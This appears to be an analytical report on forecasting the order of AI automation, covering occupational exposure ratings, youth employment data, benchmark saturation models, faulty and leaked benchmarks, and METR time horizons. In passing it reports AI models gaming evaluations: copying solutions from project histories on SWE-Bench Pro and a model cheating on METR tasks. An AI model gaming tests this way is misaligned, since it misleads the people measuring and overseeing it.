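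With context, the models put between 12% and 24% of tasks in the classes that need added vision or software that doesn't exist yet, compared with GPT-4's 41%. But six of the seven rated more tasks as fully exposed than GPT-4 had. So whether exposure looks higher or lower than in 2023 depends on how much the tasks that need added software or vision count. The table shows how many million US workers are in occupations that score above 0.5.

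| Credit for tasks that need added software or vision | 2023 index | 2026 index, not fitted to Claude use | 2026 index, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| Half | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| Full | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The credit also affects the order of occupations. At half or full credit, the fitted 2026 index and the 2023 index have a rank correlation of 0.92, which by the same rough conversion as before means they agree on the order of nearly 88% of pairs of occupations. With no credit, the correlation falls to 0.54. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no evidence can settle the right amount of credit, because it depends on what the index is for. That is true of an index meant to describe the present, but in a forecast of the order of automation, the credit is a guess about how soon companies will build the missing software, which later events can test.

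Even at half credit, some occupations changed substantially. Court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, while paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89. Much of the work in the occupations that fell is done in person or in real time, while those that rose involve a lot of document analysis.

The new ratings are better at identifying which tasks people use Claude for. Among tasks the 2023 index rated at least partly exposed, the new ratings had a concordance with use of 0.64 to 0.67, compared with 0.54 for the old ratings. Part of the gain comes from averaging ratings from seven models, which produces finer scores with fewer ties, but most of it remains when the new scores are rounded to the old three-point scale. For occupations, the new rankings were no real improvement, since their correlations with observed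 exposure were 0.69 to 0.70 and the old ranking's was 0.70.

The comparison also favours the new ratings because they were made with hindsight. The models rated the tasks in 2026, when much had already been published about how people use AI, and some versions of the index could draw on news reports or were fitted to the usage data. Even so, the concordance was 0.67, which suggests that exposure ratings are a limited guide to which desk tasks people will hand to AI next.

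### What happened to jobs

Massenkoff and McCrory compared observed exposure with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10-point increase in observed exposure. The 2023 ratings alone showed no such relationship. The comparison is weak evidence for either measure because the projections are also forecasts. Massenkoff and McCrory note that the government's past projections got the direction of change right but added little beyond what extrapolating existing trends would have predicted.

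Employment data show no widespread loss of exposed jobs so far. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month and sorted their occupations by the 2023 ratings. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment rose by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 6% overall. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, by Mehdi and Frenette, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 whether or not an occupation was exposed.

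Young workers in the US data did much worse. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other group (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. It arose mainly from employers hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more. In a national survey, Massenkoff and McCrory also found that the rate at which young people started jobs in exposed occupations had fallen by 14% since 2022, though this result was barely statistically significant.

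European and Canadian studies give mixed results. According to the Banque de France's *Generative AI*, permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Fewer contracts are ending too, and total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. In Norway, 35% of workers used generative AI in 2025, the highest share in Europe, so any effect on jobs should appear there early. Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026) reports that researchers using three methods found no evidence that AI had made young workers particularly vulnerable. A later Statistics Canada study, covered in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, reached a similar conclusion.

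The effects of AI are also hard to separate from those of remote work, since jobs done at a computer tend to be both exposed to AI and easy to do from home. HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs* describes a study by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler of 243 million hiring records from four English-speaking countries. Exposure to AI and suitability for remote work each seemed to predict the fall in early-career hiring when analyzed separately. When the researchers included both, the effect of remote work remained and that of AI largely disappeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, however, found that their gap persisted after they controlled for remote work.

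They do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys than in the ADP data. But they found that the falls in employment were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use Claude to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising where people mainly use it to help with their own work. The 2023 ratings can't be used to separate these two groups or to explain why experienced workers in the same exposed occupations had no comparable gap.

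## The order in which benchmarks saturate

Benchmarks record what AI did, whereas exposure ratings are judgements about what it could do. Each benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a marking scheme, so researchers can give it to every new model and compare the scores. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near its ceiling that researchers can no longer use it to tell them apart. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a count by Akhtar and colleagues, who found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. Forecasters can use the scores so far to predict which benchmarks will saturate next, and when.

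### From scores to a sequence

Extending each benchmark's scores in a straight line is a crude way to predict the order in which benchmarks will saturate. Scores tend to rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again when only the hardest problems are left. A single benchmark also covers a narrow range of ability. GPT-2, from 2019, was much better than its predecessor, but both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics.

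Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with both problems by putting models and benchmarks on one scale. They assume that a score depends on three numbers:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty))).

Each model has an ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. It is steep if the benchmark's problems are all about equally hard, because a model that can solve one can solve most of the others, and shallow if the benchmark mixes easy problems with very hard ones.

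These numbers can't be observed directly, so Ho and colleagues estimated them together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They used a computer to adjust all the numbers at once to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and real scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. This works because the same models were tested on several benchmarks. If some models were tested on an easy benchmark and a medium one, and others on the medium one and a hard one, the medium benchmark links the easy one to the hard one. To get enough overlap, they left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer.

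The scale has no natural zero, since adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty would not change the predictions. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

The ability of the best models rose in a fairly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), even though the calculation doesn't use release dates. A year's rise is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. When Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one bend, it rose by 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards.

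Epoch AI now publishes a version of this scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The rate for non-reasoning models was 6 points a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 were 0.84 units apart in the 2025 paper, so 14 points is about 0.6 of the paper's units. This conversion is rough, partly because Epoch AI has since changed how it fits the index (Barry 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The newest result, reported in *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026), is a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The trend line stood at about 168 then, which puts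 the model five months ahead of the trend and at the edge of its 90% prediction interval.

To get an order forecast from these numbers, a forecaster has to choose a score that counts as done. Rearranging the formula gives the ability a model needs to reach a score s:

ability needed = difficulty + ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) ÷ slope.

Take two invented benchmarks.

| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
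| Difficulty | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Slope | 2 | 6 |
| Ability needed for 50% | 2.00 | 2.30 |
| Ability needed for 90% | 3.10 | 2.67 |

For a score of 50% the logarithm is zero, so the ability needed equals the difficulty. For 90% the logarithm is about 2.20, and dividing it by the slope adds 1.10 to A's difficulty but only 0.37 to B's. If ability rises by 0.55 units a year, models reach 50% on A six or seven months before they reach it on B, but they reach 90% on B about nine months before they reach it on A. The order switches at a threshold of about 71%, so whether a forecast that AI will master A before B is right depends on the score that counts as mastery.

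The formula doesn't include the speed of progress, so doubling the speed would halve the waits between benchmarks without changing their order. Stretching the ECI scale unevenly wouldn't change the order either. It would change the predicted dates, though. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, objects that modelling assumptions determine the intervals on the ECI, as they do for IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. This is a good reason to distrust dates extrapolated from the trend.

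The method works worst for new and very hard benchmarks, which forecasters most want to place in the sequence. When every model scores close to zero, the curve is nearly flat and the scores contain little information about where it will start to rise. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of such benchmarks. If so, a forecast based on their estimates would place these benchmarks too late in the sequence.

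### One ability or many

This method gives each AI model a single ability that applies to every benchmark, from coding to chemistry. If one general ability determines performance in every domain, a lab can only make its models better at everything at once, and the order in which benchmarks saturate depends on the benchmarks alone. If models have many separate abilities, a lab can change the order by choosing which ones to work on.

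Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not to the number of abilities someone has. AI models show such correlations too. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, such as maths and coding. Some of this agreement arises because the data mix old and new models, and almost any test would rank GPT-2 below a model from 2025.

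Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. This sum accounted for about half of the variation. All its weights were positive, and the main ones were fairly similar, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) to 0.19 for the hardest part of FrontierMath. A model that did well on one of these benchmarks therefore tended to do well on the others. The analysis may overstate this tendency, because many models lacked scores on some benchmarks and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from similar cases.

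Most of the remaining variation looked like noise, but one more pattern was borderline statistically significant. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers and carrying out office tasks by themselves, but poor at vision and advanced maths. The top five were all versions of Claude, so Epoch AI called the pattern "Claudiness". Ho and colleagues found something similar in their own model's prediction errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

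Other researchers disagree about how many abilities the scores reflect. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while another that year, by Ilic, found a single general ability.

Strong correlations between benchmark scores could have two causes, and benchmark data look much the same under either. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. In the "contingent" explanation, scores rise together because customers want many skills and labs work on each of them separately. Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic put a lot of work into coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths as a result. Epoch AI considers labs' heavy spending on specialised training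 data stronger evidence, because labs would have less reason to buy it if every skill improved without separate work.

More recent models also have uneven profiles. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indices for some domains, which keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index but re-estimate a model's ability from its scores in one domain. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, a record 170 in maths, and 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. The six-point gap between Astra's maths and software scores equals about five months of general progress at 14 points a year. Specialisation of this size could reverse the order of two benchmarks expected to saturate a few months apart, but not of two expected to saturate years apart.

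High correlations between benchmarks also aren't enough to determine the order in which the benchmarks saturate. Models can rank identically on two benchmarks even if they saturate one five years before the other.

### The sequence so far

The table gives an early and a later score for five well-known benchmarks, as their makers and the AI companies reported them.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Released | Early score | Later score |
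|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | September 2020 | 43.9% (GPT-3) | 86.4% (GPT-4, March 2023) |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | March 2021 | 6.9% | 94.8% (o1, September 2024) |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | November 2023 | 39% (GPT-4) | 91.9% (Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | August 2024 | 33.2% (GPT-4o) | 80.9% (by February 2026) |
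| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many disciplines | January 2025 | 8% | 74.2% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |

Some of these scores aren't strictly comparable. The o1 result is for a sample of 500 MATH problems. Claude Fable 5.2 could use tools on Humanity's Last Exam, while the models Phan and colleagues tested when they introduced the benchmark could not, so part of the rise from 8% to 74.2% comes from the tools. GPT-3's 43.9% on MMLU was only about 19 points above the 25% expected from guessing among the four options.

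The sequence runs from exam knowledge through competition maths and graduate science to software repair and experts' hardest questions. People released the tests in the same order, so this may not be the order in which AI mastered these kinds of work. A test can't saturate before it exists, and developers usually make a new one hard enough that current models do badly on it. MMLU and MATH are the fairest pair to compare, because they came out only six months apart. The best models got close to MMLU's ceiling about a year and a half before MATH's, a much longer gap than the one between the release dates.

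### Broken tasks, leaked answers and missing tests

SWE-bench Verified was one of the most closely watched benchmarks in the sequence until OpenAI retired it in February 2026. Each task is a real problem from a software project, and automatic tests check whether a model's repair works. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented it as a more reliable, human-checked subset of an older benchmark. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) explains that OpenAI retired it because some tests were faulty and answers had leaked into training data.

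The website Useful Machines reports that OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't consistently solve, and found serious faults in the tests or problem descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some of the tests rejected repairs that worked. About 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks were faulty by this count, so a model that failed all of these and solved the rest would score about 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which may have been because models were running out of tasks they could fairly pass, not because progress was slowing. A forecaster waiting for 90% would have thought that AI still had some way to go in this domain, even though the benchmark had little left to measure.

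Leaked answers, by contrast, raise scores. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from public projects, so a model may have seen the original fix during training. The technology news site The Decoder reports that OpenAI found three leading models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorised some of these fixes. The Decoder also notes a possible strategic motive for retiring the test, since leaked answers can make a company's rivals look better.

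OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew its support less than five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. To score that high, the top model must have passed at least about a third of the broken tasks, even if it passed every sound one. Copying may explain some of this. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after catching some models taking solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

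Broken tasks can delay saturation and leaked answers can bring it forward, so two equally difficult benchmarks may saturate far apart. Forecasters need to know how much each problem affects a benchmark, but often can't find out. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe Epoch AI's reviews of eight benchmarks. One passed, three were flawed, and four had too little information for a verdict. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should publish the results of audits and leak checks, along with a second score on a cleaner set of tasks. The second score would be particularly useful for forecasting the order of saturation, because it would show whether a benchmark's place in that order depends on its faults.

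Some kinds of work never enter the sequence because nobody has built a suitable test. Ho and colleagues think their collection of benchmarks probably leans towards maths and reasoning. Epoch AI prioritises benchmarks that are widely used and not yet saturated, and its staff run only those that are easy to run. A computer-based test with automatic marking is much easier to run than one in which a robot has to repair a boiler. Epoch AI also suspects that people pay more attention to benchmarks on which the top models do badly. If so, well-known benchmarks are a biased sample of what AI can and can't do.

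A high score also doesn't mean that AI can do the corresponding job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest scores on Epoch AI's index.

### Estimating ability after saturation

Once a benchmark saturates, its scores no longer show how much better new models are. Developers can build a harder one, but that takes time and money. In October 2026, researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and several other institutions published *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, which tests whether the way a model solves easy problems reveals how it would do on harder ones. If it does, the old benchmark could still be useful.

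The researchers simulated saturation using existing models and benchmarks. They grouped models by half-year of release and used each group to make predictions about the next. A problem counted as saturated if the three most capable models in the earlier group had all solved it. The researchers gave the prediction methods transcripts of correct solutions to these problems, including the model's reasoning, messages and tool use, along with the earlier models' measured abilities. They then used the methods to estimate the newer models' ability on the harder problems. Because every transcript ended in a correct answer, the methods could not base their estimates on which problems a model had solved.

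The main experiment covered 16 newer models from late 2025 and early 2026 in science, maths, coding and cybersecurity. The researchers tried four methods. The first measured simple features of each transcript, such as its length. The second turned the text into numerical representations. The third had a language model score each transcript, and the fourth had a language model compare transcripts in pairs and judge which showed more ability. The researchers compared all four methods with a baseline that assumed every new model was as capable as the average earlier one.

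Pairwise judging did best. The table shows its average squared error in each domain, with lower numbers being better.

| Domain | Baseline | Pairwise judging |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Maths | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| All four | 1.37 | 0.26 |

Across the four domains, pairwise judging cut the error by a factor of about five. The other methods had errors between 0.86 and 1.01, and none was significantly better than the baseline overall. For pairwise judging, the improvement was statistically significant in coding and cybersecurity but not in science or maths. The baseline is easy to beat because it assumes no progress over half a year of AI development. Beating it by a factor of five doesn't show that transcripts predict ability better than extending the existing trend would.

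The judge needed different information in different domains. When the researchers removed the models' reasoning from the transcripts, the error rose three- or fourfold in coding, cybersecurity and science. When they removed tool use, it rose about fourfold in cybersecurity but hardly changed in coding. AI companies often keep their models' reasoning private, so the judge's reliance on it could be a serious limitation. However, when the researchers hid the reasoning of six commercial models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, pairwise judging still beat the baseline for all six in coding, the only domain they tested this way.

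The researchers then repeated the experiment on earlier periods in science and maths. Pairwise judging failed to beat the baseline in four of ten cases. Its worst failure was in maths in early 2025, when the first group of reasoning models appeared. The average squared error was 0.24 for three ordinary models and 6.20 for five reasoning models, all of which the judge greatly underestimated. Removing the reasoning text reduced the error only to 3.37. The method had learned how ability showed up in the transcripts of older models, but the new models solved problems differently. Anyone using it at the time would have missed most of a sudden jump in mathematical ability.

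## Time horizons and the lag between domains

Benchmark scores from different domains aren't directly comparable. If a model scores 60% on chemistry questions and 40% on office software, forecasters can't tell from the scores how far apart the two abilities are in time. A time horizon measures ability in human working time, which forecasters can compare across domains to estimate how many months one lags behind another. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

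### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure. METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who average about five years' experience, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.

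A model then attempts every task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × log₂(horizon ÷ task length))).

When a task is exactly as long as the model's horizon, the logarithm is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%. The curve has the same shape as the one Ho and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores, but here a task's difficulty is measured by how long it takes humans. The slope averaged about 0.6 on METR's original tasks, so the odds of success fall by a factor of about 1.8 each time the length doubles. With that slope, a model with a one-hour horizon should succeed on 65% of half-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks. It should reach 80% on tasks of about 12 minutes, so its 80% horizon is about a fifth of its 50% horizon.

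A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary between tasks of similar length, rather than being near 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less.

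### Nine benchmarks compared

METR's own tasks are mostly about software. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated time horizons for nine existing benchmarks, using published scores instead of new experiments. Where a benchmark had scores for individual tasks or for easy and hard groups, METR estimated the horizon and the slope. Where it had only an overall score, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and searched for the horizon that would produce that score. METR also accounted for correct guesses on multiple-choice questions.

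| Domain | Where the task lengths came from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, maths and coding | Timed attempts and estimates | Horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use | Recordings of people doing the tasks | Horizons 40 to 100 times shorter, growing at a similar rate |
| Tesla self-driving | Distance between interventions by the driver | About 0.6 doublings a year |
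| Questions about videos | Length of the video | No meaningful horizon |

Some of the task lengths were only rough estimates. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, timed himself on 28 competition maths problems and got 24 right. He estimated that coding puzzles take about 8 minutes if easy, 20 if medium and 40 if hard, based on how long similar ones had taken him when he was preparing for job interviews. METR warns that results from any single benchmark are noisy but considers the overall pattern more reliable. Horizons grew at least exponentially in every domain where METR could measure them.

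The computer-use benchmarks were OSWorld and WebArena. In OSWorld, a model operates a computer from images of the screen, and the benchmark's developers found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the failures they sampled. Inaccurate clicks can't fully explain the short horizons, since models did about as badly on WebArena, where they can read the underlying structure of web pages.

METR had to calculate the horizon for self-driving differently. It took the average distance that Tesla's system drove before the driver intervened and converted it to minutes, assuming 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If interventions come at a constant rate and are k minutes apart on average, the chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/k). This falls to 50% at t = k × ln 2, so an average gap of 100 minutes gives a horizon of 69 minutes.

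The time horizon of Tesla's self-driving system doubled about every 20 months. This is weak evidence of how fast self-driving in general was improving, because it covers only one company and drivers may turn the system on only where they trust it. METR thinks Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the data needed to calculate its horizon.

### From a ratio to a lag

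If two domains have the same doubling time, the lag between them follows from the ratio of their horizons. Suppose the leading domain's horizon is R times as long. The trailing domain has to double log₂(R) times to reach the leader's present level, so

lag = log₂(R) × doubling time.

A ratio of 50 is 5.64 doublings. With a doubling time of four months, the lag is 22.6 months, close to METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind. The agreement doesn't confirm the estimate, because both figures come from the same data. The table shows the lag in months across the ranges METR found.

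| Ratio of horizons | Doubling every 2 months | Every 4 months | Every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 11 | 21 | 32 |
| 50 | 11 | 23 | 34 |
| 100 | 13 | 27 | 40 |

An error in the doubling time changes the lag more than a similar error in the ratio does. Doubling the ratio from 50 to 100 adds only one doubling time to the lag, but tripling the doubling time triples the lag.

METR's ratio of about 50 was for March 2025, when models had horizons of roughly 100 minutes in software and therefore about two minutes in computer use. If computer-use horizons doubled every four months after that, they should be about 76 minutes in December 2026 and reach 100 minutes in February 2027. The estimate of a two-year lag therefore can't be checked yet, and OSWorld would be a poor test of it because its tasks take people a median of only 112 seconds. With a slope of 0.6, a model with a 30-minute horizon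 should complete about 92% of 112-second tasks, and one with a 76-minute horizon about 96%. A few faulty tasks could hide that difference. Testing the estimate requires computer-use tasks that take people an hour or more.

Computer use could also catch up faster than the formula predicts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every doubling in task length makes a task harder by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Of the 5.6 doublings that separated computer use from software in 2025, 3.9 lie between 2 and 30 minutes. If the same pattern holds for computer use, the lag could be well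 under two years. But Fithian's tasks were software tasks, and length may affect the difficulty of computer-use tasks differently.

A lag between horizons also isn't a lag between jobs, because jobs differ in length. The time until a model reaches a 50% success rate on a given task is

wait = log₂(task length ÷ present horizon) × doubling time.

With the March 2025 horizons and a four-month doubling time, a ten-minute office task is about nine months away and a 16-hour software project is 13 months away. The office task comes first, even though computer use lags behind software. A forecast that uses horizons to predict the order of automation therefore has to account for task length.

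### When the lag changes or disappears

The formula gives a single lag only if the horizons in both domains double at the same rate. In a hypothetical example, domain A starts with a 64-minute horizon that doubles every 12 months, and domain B starts with a 16-minute horizon that doubles every four months.

| Months from the start | Horizon in A | Horizon in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 minutes | 16 minutes |
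| 12 | 128 minutes | 128 minutes |
| 24 | 256 minutes | 1,024 minutes |

The horizon in B overtakes the horizon in A after a year. Models reach 100 minutes in A about three months before they do in B, but they reach eight hours in B about 15 months before they do in A. A forecaster who saw only the starting horizons would wrongly expect models to reach the longer tasks in A first.

If the leading domain's horizon also grows faster, the lag widens. Suppose coding and self-driving began with equal horizons, but coding's doubled every four months and self-driving's every 20. After 20 months, coding's horizon would be 16 times as long as self-driving's, and self-driving would need another 80 months to reach that level.

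The similar growth rates METR found across domains in 2025 may not last. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, which mainly cover programming and maths, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR also had little data on domains with short horizons, so it couldn't tell whether these domains usually catch up or stagnate.

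In some domains, time horizons aren't a useful comparison because longer tasks aren't much harder for AI. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slow decline would put its horizon at more than 1,000 minutes, which is a poor measure of what it could do. METR tested whether long irrelevant stretches were hiding the effect of length by running GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions labelled with the length of the relevant clips. Success fell by only about 0.9 percentage points each time that length doubled, and the data were consistent with no decline. METR suspects that a question about a long video takes no more steps to answer than one about a short clip.

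The price of a job can be a poor guide to its difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the amount a client paid did not correlate significantly with whether OpenAI's o1 model succeeded. METR excluded benchmarks from its main analysis if the slope relating task length to failure was below 0.25 for more than half of the models. At that slope, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28.

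### How precise the estimates are

In January 2026 METR's website published a list of the original paper's limitations, written by one of the paper's main authors. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The author wrote that the true figure could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because all the models attempt the same tasks and share many of the errors. Comparisons between domains benefit less from this because they use different tasks.

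The choice of tasks could also bias the measured trend, because METR mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two. Its tasks have clear goals, need little background knowledge and can usually be marked automatically. Developers can train models on similar tasks, so horizons may overstate how well a model does ordinary work. Most projects lasting months require working with a person over several exchanges. None of METR's tasks requires this, so it is unclear what a horizon of several months would mean.

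The author also warned against treating a horizon as the length of work an employer can hand over. Some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR can't estimate horizons for 99% success, because it would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. A longer horizon may also save less labour than it appears to, since a model that fails half as often may fail in ways that take longer to fix. The author still stood by the long-run trend, in which horizons double every six or seven months, and considered it more important than any single model's horizon.

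*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) supports that judgement. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would cancel out in the ratio of two domains' horizons if it affected both equally, but if it affected only one, it would change the lag by 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months at a four-month doubling time.

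Estimates for the newest models are the least certain, because METR's main set has few tasks long enough to challenge them.

| Model | When METR reported it | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11 to over 270 hours, depending on how cheating counts |
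| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by early March she thought that forecast was much too conservative.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. It also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, so its time horizon depended on how METR treated those runs. The horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust.

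In November 2026, METR added longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, though most of the human times in the new set are estimates. An earlier analysis, *METR Time Horizons*, had estimated about the same rate, tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a domain whose horizon is 50 times shorter than another's would lag it by about 20 months, provided the trailing domain had sped up too.

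### Why a one-hour horizon didn't automate one-hour jobs

In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, Ho (2025) asked why people were still writing their own emails in May 2025, when the best models had horizons of about an hour. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) Part of the answer was that horizons differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. Ho cites a similar analysis of chess by Tamay Besiroglu, who found that computers of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days at the game, though they couldn't do a day's work at anything else. At the other extreme, the best systems in 2025 completed only a little over 40% of OSWorld's tasks, most of which take people a few minutes at most. In METR's January list, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

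Ho gave two further reasons. Many jobs require high reliability, and raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cut the horizon from an hour to about 15 minutes. Extending the curve to 99% would cut it to less than a minute. Many jobs also depend on context that a model lacks. To answer an email about a project, for example, it may need details that two colleagues discussed over lunch.

Kwa, who was already working on METR's cross-domain comparison, agreed in the comments that horizons vary a lot between domains. Another commenter expected AI to improve more slowly on benchmarks that track economic value more closely. Kwa predicted instead that such tasks would be harder by a constant factor but that AI would improve on them at a similar rate. In that case, AI's performance on real work would lag its benchmark performance by a constant amount of time. For example, if real work were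 33 times harder than benchmark tasks and horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the lag would be about 18 months. If AI also improved more slowly on real work, the lag would keep growing.

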